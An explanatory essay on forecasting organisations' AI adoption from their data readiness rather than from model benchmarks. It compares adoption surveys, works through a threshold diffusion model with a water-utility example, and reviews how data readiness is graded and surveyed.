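# Forecasting AI adoption from organizational data readiness instead of model benchmarks

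## What is being forecast, and from what?

Forecasts of AI adoption estimate how widely and how soon organisations will use AI. Most forecasters start from what the best models can do and how fast they are improving. A less common approach starts from the organisations, particularly the state of their data.

Suppose two water companies, one on the coast and one inland, buy access to the same AI model on the same day. The coastal company keeps twenty years of repair records in one database, including why each pipe burst, and gauges along its mains record the water pressure every few minutes. Its engineers connect the model to all of this data and use it each morning to choose which pipes to inspect. The inland company has its repair history on paper job sheets and in spreadsheets spread across a few depots. Its staff use the model to tidy up letters to customers. A statistician who asked only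 whether each company uses AI would count the two as equal.

A forecaster may want to predict how many organisations will use AI, which ones will, or how deeply they will use it. Someone selling subscriptions may care only about the number. A water regulator would want to know which companies will use AI, and an economist estimating productivity needs to know whether those companies will use it to polish letters or to find leaks.

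### The basic terms

Adoption is an organisation's use of AI in its work. An adoption rate means little without knowing who measured it and whether they counted firms, employees or tasks. Depth of use is how extensively an organisation uses AI in its processes, from occasional chatbot questions to systems that run on the organisation's own records. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users over time, as when email went from a few university departments to nearly every office.

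A capability measure is a score for what a model can do. Some are benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems with known answers. Others estimate the longest task a model can finish, measured by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. To relate these scores to workplaces, researchers often estimate exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could in principle do or speed up. A clerk who files repair reports at the inland water company has a very exposed job, but AI can't read the reports because they are on paper and nobody has scanned them.

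Data readiness is how well an AI system can find, access and use an organisation's data for a given task, and how far that data can be trusted. The definition has to include the task. The coastal company is ready to predict burst pipes, but if a contractor holds its billing records, it may be quite unready to predict which customers will fall behind on their bills.

Data readiness has three parts. Data infrastructure means the systems that store, connect and govern an organisation's records. If a dentist's surgery uses one patient list for appointments and billing, the receptionist types a new address once. With separate lists, the surgery soon has two addresses for the same patient, and no software can tell which is right. A labelling pipeline is the people, tools and routines that attach correct answers to raw data for training or testing a model. For example, people who click "report spam"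 are labelling messages for their mail provider. Sensor coverage is the share of the relevant activity or territory that instruments record in digital form. If half the homes on a street have smart meters, the electricity supplier knows the hourly use of those homes and gets only occasional readings from the rest.

### How many organisations use AI now

Published estimates of AI adoption in the United States around the turn of 2026 ranged from 18% to 78%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares three surveys that span most of that range. The Census Bureau questions firms of every size every two weeks, the Real-Time Population Survey polls five to six thousand individuals each quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about a thousand business executives on AI in November 2025. A Census Bureau working paper, *The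 Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), adds a version of the Census figure that gives large employers more weight.

| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | December 2025 | Allen |
| 32% | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| 41% | Workers using generative AI for their job (household poll) | November 2025 | Allen |
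| 69% | Firms using AI, by executives' reports (Atlanta Fed) | November 2025 | Allen |
| 78% | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 | Allen |

Estimates of AI adoption can differ even when all of them are correct. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with ten employees each and one with 110, for 200 workers in all. Only the large firm uses AI, and 80 of its employees use it themselves. The share of firms that use AI is 10%. The employment-weighted rate, which is the share of workers at a firm that uses AI, is 55%. The share of workers who use AI themselves is 40%.

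The American economy is similarly lopsided. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, while 57% of firms have fewer than five people. Large firms also use AI more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the Census data by firm size and found that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by early October 2026, compared with 23% of firms with one to four.

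Weighting explains only part of the spread. Allen thinks the biggest driver is who gets into the sample and what the survey counts. That seems right for the gap between firms and workers, but it works less well for the gap between 32% and 78%, which use the same weighting. The Atlanta Fed's larger share of big firms can't explain the gap either, because even the Census Bureau's largest size class was at only 41% nearly a year later, and no mix of size classes at or below 41% can average 69%.

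The rest probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies, which included robotics and machine learning for data processing as well as text generation. A firm whose payment software contains a machine-learning fraud filter could truthfully select an item on that list and still answer no to the Census Bureau. Executives may also know more about their firm's AI use than Census respondents, 10 to 11% of whom said in late 2025 that they did not know whether their firm used AI. Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel some pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

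The 41% of workers is odd in another way. If every firm with an AI-using employee counted as a user, the employment-weighted share of firms should not fall below the share of workers, and the Census figure of 32% does. Part of the reason may be that a household poll reaches people whom a business survey misses. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also points to employees who use AI where the firm has not formally taken it up. Workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. (The reverse happens too: firms that use AI while their workers report no use in their tasks.)

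Forecasters need a consistent series over time, so changes in the Census Bureau's wording matter as much as any of this. Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share jumped to about 18%, so splicing the two series together shows a surge in adoption that did not happen. Allen found that measured adoption rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because factories whose office staff drafted emails with a chatbot had correctly answered no to the old question.

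On the broader wording, the national figure has since risen steadily, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to the consultant Tyler Kent's table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The wording changed again on 19 October, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The newest reading in Kent's table, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0%, so the national figure shows no obvious break. The share answering "do not know" has reached 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name is the cause.

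Other measures give different figures. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The index covers customers of Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending, and misses free tools and AI features inside other software. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares Ramp's exact figure, 55.9%, with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Benaich concludes that the percentages describe different populations and that averaging them would be meaningless, which seems clearly correct. In Europe, *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official survey by Eurostat,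 the EU's statistical office, found AI use rising from 8% of enterprises in 2023 to 20% in 2025, with Denmark highest at 42%.

The Census series also leaves out farms and armed forces, where sensors matter a great deal, so evidence about their data readiness has to come from other sources. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the series covers businesses with employees and excludes agricultural production, among other things. Armed forces fall outside it because they are not businesses.

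All of these figures count users. There is less evidence on how deeply they use AI, and what there is shows modest use so far. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the fifteen business functions the Bureau asked about, most often in sales and marketing. Only 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the household poll, compared with the 41% who used it at all. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. These figures suggest that the inland water company is the more typical user.

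### The S-shaped curve

The share of organisations using a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Few have it at first. Growth speeds up as each user makes it easier for the next to see what the technology is good for, and slows again once the remaining holdouts are mostly those with the least to gain. The standard formula is the logistic curve, A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where A is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling, r sets the speed and m is the date at which the share reaches half the ceiling. K is very hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. A curve with a ceiling of 100% drawn through two Census readings, 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026, passes 50% around the end of 2028 and reaches about 95% by 2035. A curve with a ceiling of 50% drawn through the same readings is near 41% at the end of 2028 and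 never gets past 50%. Between the two readings the curves differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point, while the real series can move by more than a point from one fortnight to the next. Forecasters therefore have to base their estimate of K on some idea of what holds organisations back.

### Capability or organisational change

One view is that capability drives adoption, and that where organisations have not taken up AI, the main reason is that the models cannot yet do the job well enough. People who hold this view tend to regard talk of slow diffusion as an excuse for the models' shortcomings. A firm with messy files can absorb a skilled new employee within weeks without first rebuilding its databases, and a model that could learn a workplace the way a person does should fit in about as easily. Payments data give this view some support. Ramp's index jumped in the months after the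 public launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and few firms can have put their records in order in that time. If this view is right, the forecaster's job is to predict model capability, and the ceiling K rises as models improve.

The rival idea is that organisational change sets the pace. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than progress in capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, and a better model does not shorten them unless someone changes how testing works. They call the opposing view technological determinism, a label its holders might not choose. Two of the three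 argued the case at greater length in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that in safety-critical fields diffusion lags decades behind invention.

Data readiness is a narrow version of the organisational view. Kapoor and colleagues list regulation, professional norms, inertia and political pushback as bottlenecks, all of which are hard to quantify. Records, labels and sensors appeal to forecasters largely because forecasters could in principle inspect them.

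Data readiness may matter more for some kinds of AI than for others. Pulito and colleagues note that generative AI often comes as a cheap public tool that demands very little of a firm's own systems, whereas machine learning and computer vision typically require deliberate investment in data, expertise and reorganisation. Both water companies could start using a chatbot the same afternoon. If that holds generally, model capability could predict fairly well how many organisations use AI, while data readiness determines how deeply they use it. People who forecast from capability and people who forecast from data readiness would then partly be forecasting different things.

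The forecasts do disagree about which organisations will adopt AI first. A model's benchmark score at any given time is the same for every buyer, so it can't identify adopters by itself. Exposure helps because it varies by line of work, as does adoption. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that about 40% of firms in the information sector and 14% in retail used AI in May 2026. Firms' own predictions of their AI use six months ahead have also been close lately, according to TechInformed (2026). But exposure can't distinguish between two water companies whose staff do the same jobs. Data readiness might, if the surveys meant to measure it are reliable.

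## Why would data readiness affect when an organisation adopts AI?

An organisation gains from an AI model only if it can give the model the facts of the case and act on the answer. Poor data makes both expensive. If fixing the records would cost more than the answers are worth, a manager has good reason to wait, however good the model is.

### From raw data to a decision

Suppose the coastal water company wants to predict which pipes will burst. It needs relevant data in digital form, such as the pressure in each pipe over the past few years. Where a stretch of main has no gauge, the past pressure readings don't exist, and spending money now cannot recover them. The company can only install a gauge and wait for new readings to accumulate.

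Someone then has to find and clean the records. The inland company has a repair history, but one depot files jobs by street name and another by pipe number, so an engineer must work out which entries concern the same pipe. A single database that gives each pipe one number saves most of this work.

An organisation should check a model's predictions against known outcomes before relying on them. The coastal company can do this because its crews recorded what happened to each pipe. It can hold back last year's bursts, have the model predict them from earlier records, and count how many it gets right. Without recorded outcomes, a manager can judge whether a prediction looks plausible but not whether it is more accurate than the foreman's guess.

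Labelling data takes time. *From Manual Observation to Automated Monitoring* (2026), a study of how much dairy calves play, used 252 hours of video from 14 farms. The researchers estimated that labelling it all by hand would take 400 to 500 hours, compared with 40 to 60 hours of human work with a computer-vision system. The first estimate looks high, since their own rate of 20 to 25 hours per farm gives 280 to 350 hours, but the saving is large either way. Most of the human work with the system went into training and checking it, and the researchers could spread that work over all 14 farms. A farmer working alone would have to do much of it for a few hours of video.

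Finally, the prediction has to reach a system that can act on it. If the coastal company's list of risky pipes arrives as an email attachment, somebody has to retype it into the software that assigns crews, and staff will probably skip that step on a busy morning.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) includes interviews with 20 teams that had built AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test cases with known answers. Two others, one of which was automating insurance approvals for clinicians, said they spent months collecting and labelling data. In five cases, older software and the security rules around it limited what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

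But all 20 systems were in use or in a pilot, including the 15 without test sets. Those teams relied on user feedback, live trials and people reading the output. So missing labels don't necessarily stop adoption. They may instead keep it shallow, because someone has to look over each answer. (The interviews could not show how many projects died for want of labels, since the researchers chose teams that had got something working.)

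Small gaps at each step also compound. If each of the four steps works for 90% of the coastal company's pipes, and the failures are unrelated, the company acts on a sound prediction for only about 66% of them.

### The threshold model

Economists have an old model for technologies that pay off for some users sooner than for others. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, traces it to his 1960s work on the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for harvesting grain. A reaper cost a fixed sum and saved labour, so it paid only on farms with enough acres of grain. Farmers in the American Midwest with the most grain bought it first. The rest followed as the machine improved and wages rose relative to its cost, which lowered the acreage needed to break even.

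The main competing explanation of the S-shaped curve is the epidemic model, in which a technology spreads as people hear about it from existing users. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls it the most common account and says its leading rival is the probit model, another name for the threshold approach. David objected to the epidemic model because well-informed farmers could still have good reasons to hold off. Hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that spread through the United States from the 1930s, offered much the same yields and prices to everyone. But to get those yields, a farmer might need fertiliser tanks, a new well, weed control and enough cash to survive a bad harvest, and farms differed a lot in whether they could afford all that.

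David's *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*, written in 1969 but not published until 2025, sets out the general version. Each potential user has some characteristic z, such as acreage, and adopts once z exceeds a threshold z*. The share of adopters is then 1 − G(z*), where G(z*) is the share of the population at or below the threshold. As the threshold falls, more users adopt. If it falls at a constant percentage rate, and z follows a common bell-like distribution called the log-logistic, the share of adopters follows a logistic curve exactly. The curve's speed r is the rate at which the threshold falls multiplied by a measure of how tightly users' values of z cluster. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, sums up the paper's result as an S-shaped curve that reflects differences among adopters. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, credit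 the approach to David, Stephen Davies's 1979 work and a 1986 paper by Ireland and Stoneman.

Formal models of how AI in particular spreads are still few, as *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) points out. A simple one puts data readiness in the place of acreage. An organisation adopts AI for a task when

B·q·d − F − K·(1 − d) > 0

Here B is what the task would be worth to the organisation with a perfect model and perfect data. Model capability, q, and the organisation's data readiness for the task, d, both run from 0 to 1. F is the fixed cost of adopting, such as staff training and a security review. K is the cost of preparing the data if none of it were ready, so an organisation that is 70% ready pays 30% of K. (This K is a cost and has nothing to do with the ceiling of the logistic curve.) Solving for d gives the lowest readiness at which adoption pays:

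d* = (F + K) / (B·q + K)

In an invented example, B = 100, F = 20 and K = 30, and organisations' readiness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the share adopting is 1 − d*. With q = 0.5, the threshold d* is 50/80, or 0.625, and 37.5% of organisations adopt.

| Model capability (q) | Cost of preparing data (K) | Readiness needed (d*) | Share adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.455 | 54.5% |
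| 1.0 | 30 | 0.385 | 61.5% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.333 | 66.7% |

*All numbers invented for illustration.*

With these numbers, cutting the cost of preparing data from 30 to 10 leads more organisations to adopt AI than perfecting the model does. Other numbers could give a different result, and in practice K may fall as q rises, because better models can do some of the data preparation, as the calf study suggests.

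Because the term B·q·d multiplies capability by readiness, a better model adds the most value for organisations that are already well prepared. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 27 to the yearly value for an organisation with d = 0.9, and 3 for one with d = 0.1. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) also multiplies the state of the best available AI by the firm's own capability, which includes its data readiness.

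The formula also understates the benefit of preparing data when the gaps can be filled. It assumes that an organisation that pays to prepare its missing data still gets a benefit limited by the readiness it started with. That is about right for pressure readings that nobody took, but wrong for paper job sheets that a clerk can scan. If preparation did fill the gaps, every organisation that paid for it would get the full B·q, and with the same invented numbers, all of them would adopt at q = 0.8. The least prepared would not adopt only if K were at least 60, twice the figure in the example. The case for data readiness therefore depends heavily on preparation being expensive or on some gaps being impossible to fill.

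### Which organisations, how many and how deeply

Most buyers can get much the same models, so we can't use q to identify which organisations will adopt. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used commercial closed models, and 14 used models without training them further. A few organisations have to settle for other models, for example because rules forbid them to share sensitive data with an outside supplier.

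In the threshold model, a better AI model leads more organisations to adopt but doesn't change the order in which they do. When q rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the new adopters are those with readiness between 0.455 and 0.625. A forecaster therefore only needs to rank organisations by readiness to predict which will adopt next. Forecasting how many will adopt is harder, because it also requires estimates of B, F, K and q, and of how readiness is distributed across the whole population.

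The ranking holds only if the organisations are otherwise alike, and they aren't. Suppose a large utility values the task at 200 and a small one at 100. At q = 0.8, the large utility adopts with a readiness of 0.3, while the small one does not adopt even at 0.4. Size could make readiness look more or less important than it is, depending on whether large organisations also have better data.

Readiness explains sudden rises in adoption poorly, because organisations replace databases and install sensors over years. If every organisation in the invented example improved its readiness by 0.02 a year, adoption would rise by about two points a year. The actual rise in Europe has been far less even. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) puts the share of EU businesses using AI at 7.7% in 2021 and 13.5% in 2024, and Eurostat puts it at 8% in 2023 and 20% in 2025. Adoption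 therefore barely moved for two years and then rose by 12 points in the next two. European firms can hardly have put their records in order that fast, so the cause was more likely something that changed for all of them at once, such as better models or cheaper and simpler tools.

Lowering the fixed cost F can have the same effect as improving the model. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the costs and savings of automating 420 visual tasks, such as inspection, in 263 American occupations. When each firm had to pay for its own system, only about 11% of the tasks, measured by pay, were worth automating. That share rose sharply when one supplier's system could serve every firm doing the same task. In the threshold example, cutting F from 20 to 5 at q = 0.8 raises adoption from 54.5% to 68.2%, with no change in the data or the model.

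The threshold determines whether an organisation adopts AI but gives little direct information about depth of use. Adopters' gains also vary widely. At q = 0.8, an organisation with readiness of 0.5 gains 5 from adopting and one with readiness of 0.9 gains 49, but a survey would count each as one adopter. Since each task has its own readiness, depth could be the number of an organisation's tasks that clear their thresholds.

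Li and colleagues found that most of the worthwhile savings came from partial automation, where AI does some of a task and people do the rest. Moving from good to nearly perfect accuracy takes disproportionately more data and computing, so firms often do best to settle for good accuracy. Their estimates cover computer vision, which tends to need a lot of task-specific data, and they expect the share worth automating to be considerably larger once language models are included. Even so, shallow use of AI may remain sensible for many firms.

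### Tools that need no internal data

Polishing a letter to a customer requires only the letter, so d = 1 for every organisation, including the inland water company with its paper job sheets. The cost of preparing data drops out, and the condition for adoption becomes B·q > F. With the numbers above, all organisations adopt at the same point, when q passes 0.2, so data readiness doesn't help predict when each one will adopt AI for this task.

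Organisations have adopted chatbots gradually. David notes that identical firms would all choose the same adoption date, so the organisations must differ in other ways, perhaps in how much they write or how long their lawyers take to approve a new supplier. A forecaster would do better to look at those differences.

The early commercial internet shows a similar split between easy and demanding uses. Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002), in *Digital Dispersion*, studied 86,879 American workplaces with more than 100 employees at the end of 2000. About 88% used the internet for email, browsing and other basic purposes, and in most industries nearly every workplace that was going to do so already did. Only 12.6% used it to change how they worked, for instance by selling online, and this deeper use followed long-standing differences between industries in their use of computers. A forecast based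 on the quality of web browsers might have got the 88% about right, but it would have helped to know which industries already relied on computers when predicting the 12.6%. That is a much cruder measure than the state of each firm's data.

### What the threshold model leaves out

A single readiness score hides where the gaps are. An organisation with excellent sensors, labels and dispatch software, but no way to match its records to its pipes, would score 75% on an average of the four steps and still get nothing useful. David calls ordering firms along one scale "a drastic simplification", but says that using several scales at once soon clutters the analysis because one has to know how they vary together.

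The formula also ignores the possibility that waiting is more profitable than adopting now. Karshenas and Stoneman require both that adoption be profitable and that delaying it not be more profitable. These two conditions coincide only for a firm that expects no change in the technology's price or number of users. The omission is serious for AI because managers have good reason to expect better models soon.

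Suppose an organisation with d = 0.8 faces a one-off cost of 26, which is F plus its share of K in the example. This year's model has q = 0.4, and next year's will have q = 1. Adopting now and keeping the old model yields 32 in each of two years, or 38 after the cost. Waiting a year yields 80 − 26 = 54. If the organisation could switch to the new model for free, adopting now would yield 86. In this example, adopting now is therefore better only if the existing system can gain more than a third of the new model's improvement. Tewari derives the general result that faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive than waiting or running a small trial. Some teams told Pan and colleagues that they keep old models running because a new model can break an agent built around the old one. A well-prepared organisation might therefore adopt later than the threshold model predicts,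 or run a trial that surveys may not count as adoption.

The model also treats each organisation as deciding alone. *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies* (Dahlke, Beck and colleagues, 2023) used the websites of 380,805 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and the links between them, to see which firms had made AI a core part of their products or processes. Firms were more likely to have done so if they were in regions and industries with a lot of AI expertise, or had close links to firms with AI knowledge. This fits the idea that firms influence one another but doesn't prove it, since similar firms tend to cluster together anyway. Websites also don't show AI that a firm uses without publicising it. If firms do influence one another, a few early adopters could set off many more adoptions without any change in q or d. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital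 Adoption Cascades* (2026) explores this with 1,000 simulated firms that watch one another's results, though it aims to explain the mechanism, not to predict real adoption.

The formula also leaves out competition, which may matter less. Karshenas and Stoneman tested several explanations for when British engineering firms bought computer-controlled machine tools. They found strong evidence that firms' own characteristics mattered and that firms learned from the technology's spread. They found little sign that firms raced to be first, or that the gains shrank as more firms adopted. But machine tools are very different from AI, and Czarnitzki and colleagues found that German firms were more likely to use AI if they faced short product life cycles, rapid technological change or a threat from new competitors. Firms in that position lose something by not adopting, and the formula doesn't include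 that loss.

Mandates have the same effect. Suppose a regulator fined water companies 20 for not using AI to look for leaks. At q = 0.8, the readiness needed for adoption would fall from 0.455 to 0.273, and adoption would rise from 54.5% to 72.7%. All the companies that adopted because of the fine would lose money on the system, so they would have an incentive to use it as little as the regulator allowed.

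## How is data readiness measured, and how reliable are the measures?

The threshold model treats readiness as a number between 0 and 1, but nobody can look up an organisation's number. Researchers and companies have tried to estimate it by grading datasets, analysing them with software, surveying firms, scoring countries and asking executives for their opinions. The results differ widely, partly because people use "ready" to mean different things.

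### Grading a dataset by hand

*Data Readiness Levels* (Lawrence, 2017) proposed a scale modeled on NASA's levels of technology maturity, and several later scales build on it. It has three bands, each with sub-levels, running from C4 (lowest) to A1 (highest). Band C covers whether people can access the data, band B whether the data faithfully record what people think they record, and band A whether they suit a particular task.

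The inland water company's repair history starts at C4, when a manager says the depots should have records going back years. Lawrence calls this hearsay data because nobody has checked that it exists. Suppose a clerk then finds 30,000 job sheets at the depots and scans them into a table. The sheets carry customers' names and addresses, so the company's lawyers have to agree to the engineers' plans for them. Once the lawyers agree and the table opens in analysis software, the data are at C1.

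An analyst then compares the table with what the depots thought they had. One depot recorded the invoice date instead of the repair date, and 4,000 sheets have no pipe number. The analyst fixes what she can and notes the rest. The table reaches B1 when she knows how far to trust it. Lawrence thinks reaching B1 is often the most expensive part of a project.

Whether data reaches the last band depends on the question. If the company wants to know how many repair crews it will need next January, the table may well be A1. For predicting which pipe will burst next, the same table stays at B1, because it lists only pipes that have burst and a model also needs data on pipes that haven't. According to *Exploratory Visual Analysis for Increasing Data Readiness in Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), a dataset may also drop back to band C if analysts find a privacy or ethical problem, as they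 would if some job sheets mentioned that a resident was on dialysis at home.

Lawrence's evidence that the levels help is two case studies, which he calls anecdotal. In one, he brought the records of 3,198 conference papers from C4 to C1. All of them were already online and raised no privacy questions. He had planned to do it in idle hours over a weekend, but it took about six working days. Even the scale's inventor badly underestimated the effort of moving up it, and the threshold model needs an estimate of that effort.

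*Data Readiness for Scientific AI at Scale* (2025) uses a different scale, with five levels: raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered (reworked into the variables a model will use) and fully AI-ready. All these scales depend on someone who knows the data well enough to grade it.

### Automated checks

Software can do part of the grading. Completeness is the share of expected values that are present, so the pipe-number column in the inland company's table scores about 87%. Duplication is one minus the share of records that are unique. A program might look for bias by comparing how often each outcome or group occurs in the data.

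In *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (2026), Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues at Jefferson Lab, an American nuclear physics laboratory, read the source code of three such packages to see how many of 26 criteria they covered. The researchers had drawn up the criteria for their own data. Together, the packages properly covered 10 of the 26, and no single package covered more than five. None properly checked where the data came from or whether the data were up to date.

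The packages also use different ideas of readiness. In deepchecks, data are ready if they won't cause a model to fail silently. In Great Expectations, they are ready if they meet rules that their owner has written. Much of the third package, AIDRIN, checks the user's descriptions of the data rather than the data themselves. It checks these descriptions only for the right field names, so an owner could pass by filling the fields with nonsense.

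Results also depend on a tool's default settings. Panta and colleagues note that deepchecks fails a dataset if its rarest outcome is less than a tenth as common as its most frequent one. The coastal company's excellent records would fail if one pipe in fifty burst each year. No completeness check would catch the worst problem with the inland company's table, which is that it leaves out some pipes, because nothing in the table shows that those pipes exist.

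Panta and colleagues decline to combine their criteria into one score, because the right weights depend on the task. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do combine theirs in *Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets*, which scores 21 public datasets on 30 attributes. The totals ranged from 0.720 to 0.964, averaging 0.879. The software's suggested scores agreed with the manually verified ones 90.5% of the time, which is encouraging, though the checkers may have been swayed if they saw the suggestions first. The totals are probably high partly because researchers had already prepared these datasets for reuse, and a builder's own site photographs would be a harder test.

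A forecaster can't do any of this for a whole economy, because it would mean getting access to the private databases of thousands of firms and then deciding which task to grade them for.

### Scoring firms and countries

Official statistical agencies survey firms about their data. In its 2018 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked companies how much of their information, such as personnel and financial records, they kept in digital form. Eurostat asks European enterprises whether they analyse data. These surveys have large samples and no sponsor with a product to sell, and economists have used the answers to compare AI users with other firms. But the questions are short and general, so a water company could truthfully report that its financial records are fully digital even if its repair records are on paper.

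Country indices are coarser still. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies and combines scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. It may help explain why AI spreads faster in one country than in another, but it cannot distinguish the two water companies, because they are in the same country and get the same score.

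### What executives report

Executives' ratings of their own organisations are much cheaper to collect. *Taming the Complexity of AI Data Readiness*, from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, surveyed 231 members of the Harvard Business Review audience in October 2025. Only 7%, or about 16 people, described their organisation's data as completely ready for AI. A survey of 515 American decision-makers by Further, a company that sells data and AI services, found a similar 5%.

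Other surveys report high data readiness. In *2026 State of Data Integrity and AI Readiness* (2026), by the business school Drexel LeBow and the software company Precisely, 88% of data leaders said they had the data readiness they needed. Researchscape's *4 in 5 enterprises say data access challenges hold back AI* (2026) reports that 84% of surveyed IT leaders were confident in their data. By contrast, Free Press Journal's *69% Of Indian Businesses Plan To Increase AI Spending* (2026) reports a figure of 3% for India.

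| Source | Who answered | Who paid, and what they sell | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Press Journal | Indian businesses | Dun & Bradstreet (business data) | Data fully AI-ready | 3% |
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 231 people involved in data decisions | Cloudera (data management software) | Data completely ready for AI | 7% |
| Researchscape | 1,270 IT leaders worldwide | Cloudera | Data fully governed | 18% |
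| Researchscape | The same | Cloudera | Confident that data are accurate, complete and aligned | 84% |
| Drexel LeBow and Precisely | 505 data leaders at large companies | Precisely (data-quality software) | Has the data readiness AI needs | 88% |

Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap between 7% and 88%. Another 15% of the Harvard Business Review respondents called their data almost completely ready and 51% somewhat ready, so 73% considered their data at least somewhat ready. Cloudera (2026) presented the findings as evidence that most enterprises remain unprepared. A sponsor with different commercial interests could have used the same answers to report that nearly three-quarters were on their way to being ready.

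The choice of respondents can matter just as much. In the new edition of the Drexel and Precisely survey, 87% of respondents thought their data were AI-ready, up from 12% a year earlier. Companies are unlikely to have improved their data that much in a year, but the respondents had changed. More than half of the earlier respondents held non-managerial jobs, and 53% worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, whereas the new survey covered only leaders at large companies. Drexel LeBow and Precisely think this change accounts for many of the differences. People who work with the data every day may see faults that their bosses don't, or large companies may have better data, and the two surveys can't separate these explanations.

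The leaders' answers also don't fit together very well. While 88% said they had the data readiness they needed, 43% named data readiness among their biggest obstacles, so at least 31% must have said both. An organization's data can be ready for a chatbot but not for a harder task, and the survey doesn't record which task each leader had in mind.

The same percentage can refer to different measures of readiness. Brown (2026), in *AI Didn't Invent Your Data Problem*, noticed that the consultancy Accenture had also published a figure of 7% in 2026. Accenture's figure is the share of companies with the data capabilities to scale advanced AI, while the other is the share of executives who call their data completely ready.

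### Few are ready, but many use AI

If only 7% of organisations have data that are completely ready, it seems odd that so many use AI. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms was already about 18% in December 2025. Among the IT leaders in the Cloudera survey, Researchscape reports that 96% had built AI into core business processes, though Cloudera's *The Data Readiness Index* (2026) seems to attribute that figure to an earlier survey. (The respondents to these surveys mostly work at much larger organisations than the typical American firm, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.)

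In the threshold model, organisations adopt AI well before their data is completely ready, and some tools need no internal data at all. An executive whose organisation had a data readiness of 0.9 might still hesitate to tick "completely ready". The share of organisations using AI has already passed the 7% who chose that answer, though complete readiness may matter for deeper uses.

### Why these surveys can't show that data readiness drives adoption

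The Harvard Business Review survey included only people whose organisations were using, testing or considering AI, so it can't show whether readiness separates adopters from the rest. In a hypothetical sample of 100 organisations that use AI and 100 that don't, 7 of the users might be completely ready. If 7 of the non-users are ready too, readiness makes no difference. If only 1 of them is ready, then 7 of the 8 ready organisations use AI, compared with 93 of the other 192. Distinguishing between these cases requires surveying the non-users as well.

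The sponsors also have an interest in the answer, which doesn't make their numbers false but does affect which questions they ask and which results they headline. Page (2026), in *AI projects stalling because organisations aren't data-ready*, reports that over 86% of companies in a survey by Iron Mountain, which sells information storage and management, had AI projects delayed or cancelled over data concerns in the past year. Page adds that 38% of these were significant delays or cancellations, which would be about a third of all the companies. That is close to the 37% in Further's survey who had paused, scaled back or abandoned a project because of poor data, so the surveys may be picking up a real problem.

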